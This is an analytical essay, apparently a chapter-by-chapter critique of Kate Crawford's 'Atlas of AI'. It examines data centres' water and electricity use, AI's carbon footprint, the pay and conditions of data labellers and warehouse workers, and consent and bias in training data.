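The data centre belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, and is in Bluffdale, Utah. The figure of 1.7 million gallons of water a day was published before anyone had measured the centre's use. KSL's local news report *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* traces the figure to an initial estimate of 1,200 gallons a minute, and says newer estimates were already closer to half that. The water district's chief engineer thought the centre's demand would be similar to a soft drink bottling plant's.

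Crawford calls the figure an estimate and says that local journalists tried to confirm it, but the NSA refused on grounds of national security. Journalists have since obtained the readings through public records requests. The site used over 128 million gallons in the year to May 2022, according to the Standard-Examiner, a Utah newspaper, and over 126 million in the year to September 2025, according to a joint investigation by The Salt Lake Tribune and the environmental news site Grist. The later figure is about 345,000 gallons a day, a fifth of the early estimate.

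Turning Point's review keeps Crawford's qualification and names the NSA. Afary, writing in August 2026, also calls the figure an estimate, but leaves out the NSA and says that a single data centre "now uses" this much water every day. Bluffdale is an odd example of AI's water use, because the NSA built it to store and analyse intelligence and nobody outside the agency knows how much of that work involves AI.

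### How much electricity data centres use now

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's report *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). If the ICT sector's 1,100 terawatt-hours are about 4 per cent of the world's electricity, as Ericsson says, data centres use a little under 2 per cent.

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours, under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is about 390 terawatt-hours, or four-fifths of what all data centres used in 2025. The agency's previous projection for 2030 was 945 terawatt-hours.

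AI's share of the 485 terawatt-hours is harder to estimate because companies run AI and ordinary computing in the same buildings and seldom separate the two. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI's power demand could reach about 23 gigawatts in 2025, according to Particle's *AI's 2025 Emissions May Match New York City*, a summary of his paper. At that level all year, AI would use about 200 terawatt-hours, or two-fifths of the data-centre total. The real share was probably lower because demand was climbing during the year.

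Outsiders' estimates can also be too low. In December 2023 Fortune reported with alarm a projection that new AI servers from Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would use over 85 terawatt-hours a year by 2027. De Vries-Gao's figure covers all AI hardware, so the two are not strictly comparable, but AI seems to have passed that level well before 2027.

### From one query to a yearly total

The most quoted company figures for a single query date from 2025. In June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, but he didn't explain how he got the number. In August, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. According to a review of AI's footprint by glia.ca (2026), measured figures like Google's were lower than earlier guesses, while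 the industry's total consumption kept rising.

Patterson and colleagues' formula for a model's carbon footprint adds the electricity used for training to the electricity used for queries, then multiplies the total by the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour. The electricity used for queries is the number of queries times the electricity each one uses. This is easy to work out for ChatGPT, which was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025 by OpenAI's count.

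- One day: 2.5 billion × 0.34 watt-hours = 850 megawatt-hours.
- One year: 850 megawatt-hours × 365 = about 310,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.31 terawatt-hours.

Someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day uses about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour, which is too little to feel guilty about. All the users together need as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes, and answering their questions uses as much every day and a half as training GPT-3 did. Training was the right thing to worry about in 2019, when few people used language models, but answering questions soon takes more electricity than training for a popular chatbot.

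But de Vries-Gao's total for AI is about 650 times larger than 0.31 terawatt-hours. Even if every other chatbot were as busy as ChatGPT, text prompts of this kind would not come close to accounting for the difference.

Some of the rest is training, and some is AI that nobody prompts, such as the systems that choose advertisements or summarise search results. Other requests use much more electricity. Prospect, drawing on a synthesis in MIT Technology Review, reports that researching some questions and producing an image and a five-second video could take as much electricity as running a microwave oven for three and a half hours. At 800 watts that is 2.8 kilowatt-hours, nearly 12,000 times as much as Google's median text prompt. Google's choice of the median also matters, because half of all prompts use more than the median and a few could use thousands of times more without changing it.

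Agents, programs that work through a long task by calling a model repeatedly, may matter most. If one agent task used a thousand times the electricity of a chat query, and people and companies started 100 million such tasks a day, those tasks would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year. That is forty times the total for ChatGPT's prompts, from a twenty-fifth as many requests. The electricity per task and the number of tasks are both assumptions, but they show why the electricity used by a chat message is a poor guide to AI's overall electricity use.

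### Carbon from running, and carbon from building

Emissions depend on how much electricity data centres use and how it is generated. At the American average that Patterson and colleagues use, 0.429 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025 would emit about 208 million tonnes. That is around 0.4 per cent of world emissions, and a thousand terawatt-hours would account for about 0.8 per cent. Emissions are higher on coal-heavy grids, and Crawford reports that China's data centres drew 73 per cent of their power from coal. For AI alone, de Vries-Gao estimates emissions of between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025, comparable to those of New York City.

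Companies often report much lower emissions because they subtract the clean power they buy. At Google's data centre in Iowa, the local grid emitted 0.478 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in 2020. Google counted 0.080 after subtracting the wind power it had bought for the same hours. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 8,930 tonnes based on the local grid's emissions, and zero after accounting for Meta's clean power purchases.

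Patterson and colleagues defend the subtraction by saying that Google's contracts pay for new wind and solar plants. That is a good argument where the plants are new. But MIT professor John Sterman describes a technology company that claimed carbon-free power for an AI data centre by buying the output of an existing nuclear plant. The plant's earlier customers then have to get their electricity elsewhere, quite possibly from gas. According to MIT Sloan, claims like this do not reflect a real cut in emissions.

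All of these emissions come from operation. Making the chips and constructing the buildings also causes emissions, before the first query. Companies usually spread these over the life of the equipment, so a chip that lasts three years adds twice as much per year as one that lasts six. Clean power for the data centre doesn't reduce them, because the factories are elsewhere. Kolasi's *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips and uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, most of which comes from coal and gas.

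Estimates can differ greatly depending on what the analyst includes. Kolasi attributes about 1.2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to AI, roughly eight times the top of de Vries-Gao's range and about three times the emissions calculated above for running every data centre in the world. A figure that high must include much more than the electricity for AI computing, and Kolasi's account of the boom covers chip factories, power plants, transmission networks and robotic warehouses. This is close to Crawford's definition of AI as an industry. It is a legitimate way to count, but the result is not directly comparable with a figure for the electricity used in one query.

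### Water withdrawn and water consumed

A data centre's water withdrawal is the amount it takes from a river, a well or the public supply, and its consumption is the part it doesn't return. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, and up to 85 per cent of the water drawn can be lost this way, according to Blue Amp's *The Cloud Has to Land Somewhere*. The rest drains away and may be available again after treatment. Consumption is the better measure of how much water the area loses, but withdrawal better reflects the demand on a town's pipes and wells.

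A site can also recirculate the same water in closed pipes. Novva, a data-centre company in Utah, filled such a system once with 55,000 gallons, and its chief executive told Grist that evaporative cooling would have used around 250 million gallons a year. Closed systems use more electricity, however, and power stations also evaporate water, so some of the saving at the site may be offset by extra consumption at a gas or coal plant.

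The readings that the Tribune obtained for the year to September 2025 vary enormously.

| Utah data centre | Water used in a year, in gallons |
|---|---|
| NSA, Bluffdale | 126 million |
| Aligned, West Valley | 80 million |
| Aligned, West Jordan | 47.4 million |
| eBay, South Jordan | 19.5 million |
| DataBank, Bluffdale | 7.7 million |
| Novva, West Jordan | 3 million |

Water use varies too much between data centres for any one to represent the industry, and the NSA's, which opened in 2013, is an especially poor example. DataBank has two and a half times as much data-centre space as the NSA but uses a sixteenth of the water. Novva used two-thirds of its 3 million gallons on landscaping. Even the NSA's water use is modest compared with that of other users in the desert, such as a golf resort in the south of the state that used 307 million gallons in a year.

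American data centres consumed an estimated 17.4 billion gallons (66 billion litres) of water in 2023, according to Blue Amp. De Vries-Gao's estimate for AI worldwide in 2025 is higher, at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres, most likely because he also counts the water used to generate the electricity. Particle's summary compares this to the world's consumption of bottled water, but the top of his range is only about 0.02 per cent of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of water that people withdraw each year, mostly for farming.

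Water figures are easy to get wrong by a very large factor. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. Google expected it to use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this could be more than a thousand times what the district's 88,000 or so residents consumed. The writer Andy Masley challenged the comparison, and arithmetic shows that he was right. That rate is 14.6 million litres a day. If that were a thousand times the residents' consumption, each resident would have used about a sixth of a litre a day, less than a glass.

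The mistake came from confusing litres with cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger, and Hao has issued a correction. On the corrected figures, each resident uses about 166 litres, which is normal, and the data centre would have needed about as much water as all the residents together. They had good reason to object to that during a drought. Like the Bluffdale number, though, the data centre's figure was planned rather than measured.

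### A small share of the world, a large share of a town

Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of 16,000 people, used 355 million gallons of water in 2021. This was roughly a quarter of the city's water use, according to Fortune (2026), but only about 2 per cent of what American data centres consumed in 2023. In Newton County, Georgia, a Meta data centre reportedly disrupted nearby private wells, and families had to haul water. Grist reports that almost a third of American data centres are in areas of high or extremely high water stress. The effects on local water supplies have to be assessed separately from the world total.

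Electricity has the same pattern. According to an MIT Technology Review article reposted by Writing Partners, AI and data centres are expected to account for 22 per cent of new electricity demand, less than half of what electric vehicles will add. The article still describes data centres as the most urgent part of that demand, because they are growing fast and cluster in a few places. Carbon is different because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so the global share is what matters for the climate.

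Whether that share stays small depends on whether efficiency improves as fast as use grows. For years it did. Patterson and colleagues cite a study in *Science* that found data centres' energy use had risen by only 6 per cent since 2010, while their computing capacity rose by 550 per cent. They concluded in 2021 that the "long-feared explosion" in energy use had not happened.

It has since begun, even though efficiency is improving faster than ever. Google says the electricity used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, but its data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Meta's site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, used less than half as much water per unit of electricity in 2024 as in 2021. But its electricity use rose nearly fivefold over that period, to more than a million megawatt-hours, so the water it took from the town slightly more than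 doubled.

The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Something similar seems to be happening with AI. If each task takes a tenth of the electricity but people request twenty times as many tasks, consumption doubles. Demand may not always grow faster than efficiency, and it didn't in the 2010s, but the International Energy Agency's projection implies that it will for the rest of this decade.

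### What companies still don't disclose

Crawford wrote in 2021 that the exact energy use of the industry's AI models was among its "highly guarded corporate secrets". This remains largely true. Google's figure for a median prompt excludes training and video and comes without the number of prompts, so nobody can calculate a total from it. Prospect reports that the companies behind the most popular tools don't disclose how many data centres and processors those tools use, so researchers have to extrapolate from less powerful models whose workings are public. De Vries-Gao's highest estimates are more than twice his lowest because companies rarely report AI separately from their other computing.

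Cities have sometimes helped technology companies keep their water use secret. In 2018 Eagle Mountain agreed by contract to keep Meta's monthly water use confidential and to alert the company whenever anyone asked for its records, although Meta now publishes a yearly figure. The city of The Dalles sued a local newspaper to stop it from getting Google's water figures, arguing that they were a trade secret, and Google paid for the lawsuit.

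Crawford thinks this ignorance benefits the industry. It has also led to the exaggerated estimates the industry complains about. Strubell's team overestimated the emissions from Google's neural architecture search because the published paper didn't make clear how small the test task was. The figure of 1.7 million gallons persisted for years because the NSA would not release a meter reading. Patterson and colleagues found that outsiders' estimates for papers that omitted emissions were off by factors of 100 to 100,000, and recommended that developers publish the numbers themselves.

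Utah's legislature considered a bill in 2026, sponsored by the Republican Jill Koford, that would make data centres report their water use to the state. The state would publish only combined figures, so the public could not compare individual sites. One data centre in Bluffdale, for example, uses sixteen times as much water as a larger one nearby.

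## Who does the hidden work behind AI, and on what terms?

After minerals and energy, Crawford turns to labour, where she makes two claims that she seldom separates. The first is that AI depends on a great deal of badly paid human work that customers never see, such as that of a Venezuelan schoolboy who labels cars in photographs for a few cents. The second is that employers use AI to control how people work, as when a warehouse employee's scanner times her. Either claim could be true without the other, and a law that helps the schoolboy may not help the warehouse employee.

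### The picking rate

The labour chapter of *Atlas of AI* begins in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, that has fourteen miles of conveyor belts. Robots carry towers of goods weighing up to 3,000 pounds to the workers, who take out what customers have ordered. Shifts last ten hours, with an unpaid half-hour for a meal and no more than fifteen minutes "off task". Everyone must meet a picking rate, the number of items to select and pack in the time allowed. Crawford noticed knee braces, elbow bandages and wrist guards, and when she mentioned them, her guide pointed out the vending machines that stock painkillers.

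People still do the picking in warehouses because robots have trouble with oddly shaped objects. In *Artificial Intelligence and work*, a review of social science research, Deranty and Corbin (2022) add that companies keep people in some warehouse tasks because people do them better or more cheaply than machines. So Crawford asks how far employers already treat workers like robots, rather than whether robots will replace them.

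Crawford's best evidence comes from Minnesota. Abdi Muse, who ran a community organisation for East African workers there, told her that Amazon fired people if their work rate dropped three times, however long they had worked there. When the workers protested, Amazon's representatives would discuss other complaints but not the rate, which they called "our business model". Nobody in Minnesota could ease the rate a little, as a foreman who sets the pace can, because Amazon's executives and engineers in Seattle had set it and built it into the software.

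Crawford sees all this as a return to old factory methods. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 1820s and 1830s, also thought of a factory as a kind of computer. He believed its value came from the design of the process, and that workers mostly introduced errors. In the 1870s Chicago's meat packers divided butchery into steps so simple that almost anyone could do one. Frederick Winslow Taylor then used a stopwatch to time the separate motions within a task, and Henry Ford also walked his assembly line with a stopwatch. McDonald's now allows twenty-two seconds to assemble a sandwich and fourteen to wrap it. In Crawford's view, employers can now for the first time record every small movement of every worker without sending anyone to watch.

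Very little of this warehouse monitoring requires machine learning. Crawford admits that only some systems use it, and a scanner, a clock and a target are enough to enforce a picking rate. The warehouse belongs in a book about AI mainly because she defines AI so broadly.

One of the chapter's statistics was already out of date when the book was published. Crawford writes that 94 per cent of new American jobs between 2005 and 2015 were "alternative work", outside full-time salaried employment. The economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who produced the estimate, revised it sharply downwards in 2019, after a large government survey found little change in the share of such jobs.

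### What data workers do

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for tiny online tasks, in 2005. The company's software had failed to spot duplicate pages on its shopping site, so its engineers paid people to find them. The name comes from a fake chess-playing machine of 1770 that had a human player hidden in its cabinet, and Jeff Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence".

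Crawford uses the term "Potemkin AI" for products sold as automated when people do the work. The start-up x.ai sold a scheduling assistant called Amy, but contract workers checked and rewrote its emails in shifts of up to fourteen hours. The practice has continued. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he had told investors AI completed purchases that contractors in the Philippines were making by hand.

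Crawford discusses faked automation together with the labelling of training data, but they are different. The scheduling assistant Amy stopped working if its staff went home, whereas people who label photographs help to build a program that can later run without them. Labelling is a normal stage of production, and the main complaint about it concerns pay and conditions.

Julian Posada's *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), an extract from his book *Platform Extractivism*, draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and on the instructions that platforms gave them. Posada follows one family who had moved to Colombia and returned when both parents lost their livelihoods because of the pandemic. The father had trained as a computer science teacher. Their son opened an account on a platform called Hive, using an old laptop from a government scheme for schoolchildren.

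The boy labelled cars, signs, buildings and roads in photographs. In a typical task, the worker sees a street scene, draws a box around each car, adjusts it to fit, and picks "car" from a list. The labelled boxes become training data.

The boy eventually earned 18 cents. His father then made just over $2 on his first day, and soon the whole family was working. The children did tasks involving roads, the mother supermarket products and the father goods in warehouses. In December 2020 they found a better-paid task, labelling objects in flats from footage shot at ground level, and earned $20 in a day. Within weeks the pay had dropped sharply and the task had disappeared. By the summer their work on Hive no longer brought in $5 a week, the minimum they could withdraw.

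Posada says the labour of families like this one helped make ChatGPT and its rivals possible. That is hard to establish for this family, because pictures of roads and supermarket shelves are more obviously useful for self-driving cars and shop robots than for a chatbot.

### What the work pays

Thirty-eight interviews can show how the work feels and how suddenly pay changes, but can't establish a typical wage. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Hara, Adams and colleagues, measured pay with a browser plug-in rather than self-reports. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plug-in logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers who chose to install it, recording each task's reward and when the worker accepted and submitted it. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and the mean was $3.13. Only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal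 minimum wage.

Low prices only partly explained the low pay. The average customer paid $11.58 an hour, but the customers who paid least posted far more work. Workers also earned nothing for time spent looking for tasks, or for tasks that they abandoned or customers rejected. For example, a ten-cent task that takes two minutes pays $3 an hour. If finding it takes another minute, the pay falls to $2, and if customers also reject one task in ten, it falls to $1.80. In the logs, the median stretch of work paid $3.18 an hour when Hara and colleagues left out the gaps between tasks, and $1.77 when they counted gaps of up to a minute.

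Many people in the sample were only trying the site. Half the sample logged about six hours or less, and the median worker made $11.90 in total. The $1.77 figure therefore describes the typical plug-in user, and experienced workers may have earned more. But in a survey that Crawford cites, the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) questioned 3,500 online workers in 75 countries and found that a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage, although most were highly educated.

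The most influential report on this kind of work appeared in *TIME* in January 2023. OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a program to detect violent and abusive text, so that ChatGPT wouldn't produce it. It hired Sama, an outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, where about three dozen people read passages describing child abuse, murder and torture and labelled them by type. The magazine's reporter saw contracts and payslips and interviewed four of the workers, who all said the job had left them mentally scarred. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama said the fee also had to cover its managers, buildings and other costs.

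Crawford thinks customers ignore such workers because fair pay would make AI more expensive, but in this case the difference would have been small. If Sama had doubled a $2 wage and passed on the whole cost, the hourly fee OpenAI paid would have risen by 16 per cent. On contracts worth about $200,000, that would have been some $32,000, which is negligible beside the cost of building ChatGPT.

Sama's staff also did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, deciding which posts and videos to remove. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one moderator, a former university science teacher who came across his friends' faces after a few weeks in the job. Moderation serves social networks more than AI systems, although companies can use moderators' decisions as training data. In Nairobi, people doing the two kinds of work have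 had the same employer, worked in the same building and, recently, had the same lawyers.

*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, grew out of fieldwork on data annotation in East Africa. It is more a set of portraits than a survey, and it covers much more than labelling. One chapter is about a European voice actor who competes for work with a synthetic copy of her voice. The book is most useful to Crawford's argument where it shows annotation as office work, with shifts, supervisors and targets. People in the same office can organise much more easily than a family logging in from home.

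### What has changed since 2021

Mechanical Turk, the chapter's main example of hidden work, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported that Amazon gave no specific reason. But AI systems had been taking over some of the simple tasks that Mechanical Turk's customers used to post.

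Language models already do some of this work. In 2023 the political scientists Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers sort the same tweets and news articles by topic and stance. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, around a thirtieth of what the workers cost. Another team estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers it hired on Mechanical Turk for a summarising task used a language model to do it. AI developers also use one model to rate another's answers. In 2022 Anthropic had a model judge whether responses were harmful according to a written list of principles.

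Companies have started to pay well for labels that models can't yet supply. Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write hard questions and grade the answers, said in October 2025 that it had about 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average and $1.5 million a day in total. At $85 an hour, that is about 17,600 hours of work a day, or 35 minutes per person, so most of them can't be making a full-time living from it, despite the high hourly rate.

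| Workers | Pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 2014–2017 | $1.77 an hour (median) | Task logs, Hara and colleagues |
| Venezuelan family on Hive, 2020–2021 | $20 on the best day, later under $5 a week | Interview, Posada |
| Sama staff labelling text for OpenAI | $1.32 to $2 an hour, take-home | Payslips and contracts, *TIME* |
| Mercor's contractors, 2025 | Over $85 an hour (mean) | The company |

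Crawford was right that AI needed hidden human work, but the work has changed. She wrote that it would remain a "core logic" of AI until somebody found another way to build large systems, and somebody has now found another way to produce simple labels. The low-paid work that remains seems to be mostly tasks that models do unreliably or that companies don't trust them to do alone, such as judging violent videos and checking camera footage. This work is also precarious. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

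### Does software make warehouses more dangerous?

Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for software that sets tasks, targets and schedules or judges performance, as a supervisor would. France's data protection authority described in detail how this worked at Amazon's French warehouse company when it fined the company in December 2023. The workers' scanners flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because working that fast might lead to mistakes, and anyone who paused for ten minutes or more.

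Fairwork (2025) reports that an algorithm sets the target for Amazon's warehouse staff in Britain, and that they too call it "the rate". Mark Graham directs the Fairwork research project, so its report and *Feeding the Machine* aren't fully independent of each other. But workers in Britain and Minnesota describe much the same system.

The evidence on injuries is mostly American, because employers there have to report them. In December 2024 a Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders found that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. Amazon is large enough to raise that average itself, so the gap with other companies is wider. The committee also obtained an internal Amazon study that linked the pace of work to injuries and recommended disciplining workers less for working slowly. Amazon had declined to do so. It replied that the study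 was flawed, that it records injuries more diligently than its competitors, and that its injury rate has fallen since 2019.

Workers' own accounts fit the committee's findings. Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 2023, and 41 per cent said they had been injured on the job. The survey was online, and injured workers may have been more likely to answer.

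None of this isolates the effect of software, because Amazon's warehouses differ from others in their goods, robots and staff turnover as well as in how they monitor people. A study of injury records by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran comes closer to testing the technology. It found fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses but more of the less serious ones. A likely explanation is that robots take over the walking and heavy moving, while people repeat a few motions faster. The findings support Crawford's worry about pace, but they also mean automation has made some of the work safer, which she doesn't consider.

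Jacobin's *A Sober Look at Amazon's Automation Drive* (2025) points out that Amazon still depends on human labour after deploying its millionth robot, and expects more surveillance and discipline rather than mass unemployment. Jacobin is a socialist magazine that wants Amazon's workers to unionise, which would be difficult if their jobs were about to disappear. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025), a study of how warehouse workers experience working alongside robots, refers in its subtitle to "the persistence of tough jobs".

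Crawford also expected office workers to come under the same kind of control, and there are early signs that this is happening. In *At Amazon Coder Jobs Have Begun to Resemble Warehouse Work* (2025), engineers say that AI tools have shortened their projects and left less time to reflect. The economist Lawrence Katz says that a programmer on a two-month project used to have slack because nobody could monitor it, and now "you have the whole thing monitored". The evidence comes from a few interviews, and one of the engineers reported only modest gains from AI.

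### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

A wage of $2 an hour is worth more in Nairobi than in New York. *TIME* reported that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Some of the people who labelled text for OpenAI earned more than that, and others earned less. In Venezuela, where the monthly minimum wage was worth only a few dollars, $20 in a day was a lot of money. Posada's family told him they were grateful for what the platforms had once given them. Amazon's minimum of $15 an hour, which Crawford's guide was keen to mention, was about twice the American federal minimum.

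One argument is that if nobody forced these people to take the work, it must have been better than their other options, so critics who drive it away will leave them poorer. The closure of Mechanical Turk gives this some support. Schlosser (2026), in *'Losing a piece of my life'*, found nostalgia and anxiety in the workers' forums, which suggests that the job was not purely a burden to them.

A job can be someone's best option and still be a bad deal. Kauffman (2026), a former Mechanical Turk worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that she started on the site in 2015, when an illness meant she had to work from home, and had "no meaningful choice" about the pay. Other workers were single parents, carers and people with disabilities. An employer can pay such people very little because their alternatives are so poor, so their willingness to accept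 the work is weak evidence that the pay is fair.

Hourly pay also doesn't show how secure the work is or what lasting harm it may do. Posada's family couldn't plan around $20 a day because the income lasted only a few weeks. Workers on Mechanical Turk got about a month's notice that the platform was closing. People who read descriptions of torture may need treatment long after the contract ends, and the wage seldom covers it. Workers have little power to bargain over any of this, as the dispute over the rate in Minnesota showed.

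### What courts and lawmakers have done

The main court cases over whether a technology company is responsible for people it hires through a contractor are in Kenya. Former Facebook moderators sued Meta and its contractor Sama, and Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company that didn't employ the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the cases could go ahead. That December, lawyers filed medical reports in which a Nairobi psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. All of them were claimants, so the reports can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

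Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports a later suit, which works out at 120 million shillings (a little over $900,000) per person. One plaintiff accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who stepped out of line. The question of who is accountable was still open when Ngugi (2026) wrote about the dispute in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* in mid-November.

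A broader Kenyan ruling may matter as much as the damages. It gives outsourced workers in any industry the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion piece about a separate case, however, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

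On 12 June 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty with binding standards for platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) says it covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation as well as taxis and deliveries. The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. Their governments must make sure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work and are paid. Some protections, including collective bargaining and a ban on child labour, apply even to the genuinely self-employed.

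The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Where the facts suggest that a platform controls a worker, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms may not use software alone to dismiss workers or close their accounts, and they may not process data about workers' emotional states. The directive covers only people who work in the EU, so it does not protect a labeller in Caracas or Nairobi, even when the customer is European.

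Neither the treaty nor the directive does much for Amazon's warehouse staff, who are mostly employees already and don't get their work through a platform. American states have passed separate laws for them. Since 2022 California has required warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent meal or toilet breaks. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon contested the fine, saying it has no fixed quotas. Minnesota, where Amazon had refused to discuss the rate, passed a similar law in 2023 after Muse's old organisation campaigned for it.

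## What did Crawford say about training data and emotion recognition, and did it hold up?

In her chapters on data, classification and affect, Crawford argues that engineers take people's records without asking, sort the people into categories that carry old prejudices, and sell the results as objective measurement. The Mechanical Turk workers who labelled pictures for ImageNet, for example, sorted about fifty a minute, and many of the pictures showed people who had never heard of the project. Research and law have largely supported her on emotion recognition. Her record on consent is worse, because her own exhibition did some of what she accuses the industry of doing.

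### Mug shots and emails

The data chapter opens with police mug shots that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, gives to developers of facial recognition. The people in them were each arrested several times and have since died. Repeat arrests make the pictures useful because developers can test whether a program matches photos of the same person taken years apart. A review of the chapter, published on the academic network HASTAC, points out that neither the people nor their families had a say in this. Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18* reports that NIST maintained another such collection for decades, with mug shots of 1,573 people, 175 of them minors, until the site asked about it.

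The Enron emails became training data in a different way. After the energy company collapsed in 2001, a federal regulator investigating it published about half a million messages from some 150 employees. Language researchers eagerly used them because real office email is hard to get. Crawford's second worry is that a program trained on Enron's emails learns how people at an energy company wrote, which is quite different from what it would learn from the discussion site Reddit.

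Removing names doesn't always protect people. New York released supposedly anonymous records of taxi journeys, and outsiders soon worked out drivers' incomes and home addresses. Researchers at Duke University filmed more than 2,000 students without their knowledge and published the footage for others to use.

HASTAC's reviewer thinks filming people secretly is plainly wrong, but doubts that copying photographs from the web is wrong, because people posted them publicly and accepted a site's terms. The distinction is reasonable, but the person in a photograph is often not the person who posted it. Even someone who posted her own picture in 2008 could hardly have foreseen that it would be used to train facial recognition.

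### Skulls and résumés

Crawford begins the classification chapter with the skulls collected by Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century American doctor who filled them with lead shot to measure their volume and then ranked the races by the results. She writes that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould "reweighed the skulls" and found that Morton had unconsciously fudged his numbers. But Gould had only reanalysed Morton's published figures. The anthropologist Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured about 300 of the skulls for a 2011 paper and found Morton's measurements mostly accurate. This hardly damages Crawford's argument, because she thinks Morton's worst error was ranking the races at all, which better measurements could not have fixed.

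Amazon's hiring tool is Crawford's clearest example of a new system reproducing old prejudice. The program, begun in 2014, rated applicants from one to five stars, as customers rate products on Amazon. It tracked 50,000 terms from past résumés. Because every engineer listed programming languages, the program gave them little weight and relied more on subtler cues, such as the verbs "executed" and "captured". It also marked down graduates of women's colleges. Amazon's engineers removed the explicit references to gender, but the program still favored men because of how they phrased their résumés.

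Crawford says recruiters used the tool alongside their usual methods. Amazon told Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters also reported that the tool often recommended unqualified people. The case is good evidence that a program can copy a company's past hiring, but weak evidence of how many applicants the tool hurt.

Crawford concludes that bias is "a feature of classification itself" rather than a bug, and HASTAC's review of this chapter, *Kate Crawford's "Atlas of AI"*, agrees. She therefore distrusts attempts to fix it with better data. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess gender from a face. The error rate reached about 35 per cent for darker-skinned women but stayed below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. IBM responded with Diversity in Faces, a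 set of about a million photographs from the website Flickr with measurements of noses, brows and lips. Crawford compares this to Morton's work. IBM had not asked the people in the photographs for permission, and a wider range of faces also makes surveillance more effective.

But Buolamwini and Gebru had to sort faces by gender and skin type to find the gap. A regulator checking whether a hiring program discriminates has to sort the applicants too. Crawford is right that better accuracy doesn't make every use acceptable, but if her suspicion of classifying people at all were taken literally, it would rule out the audits that exposed the problem.

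### What ImageNet called people

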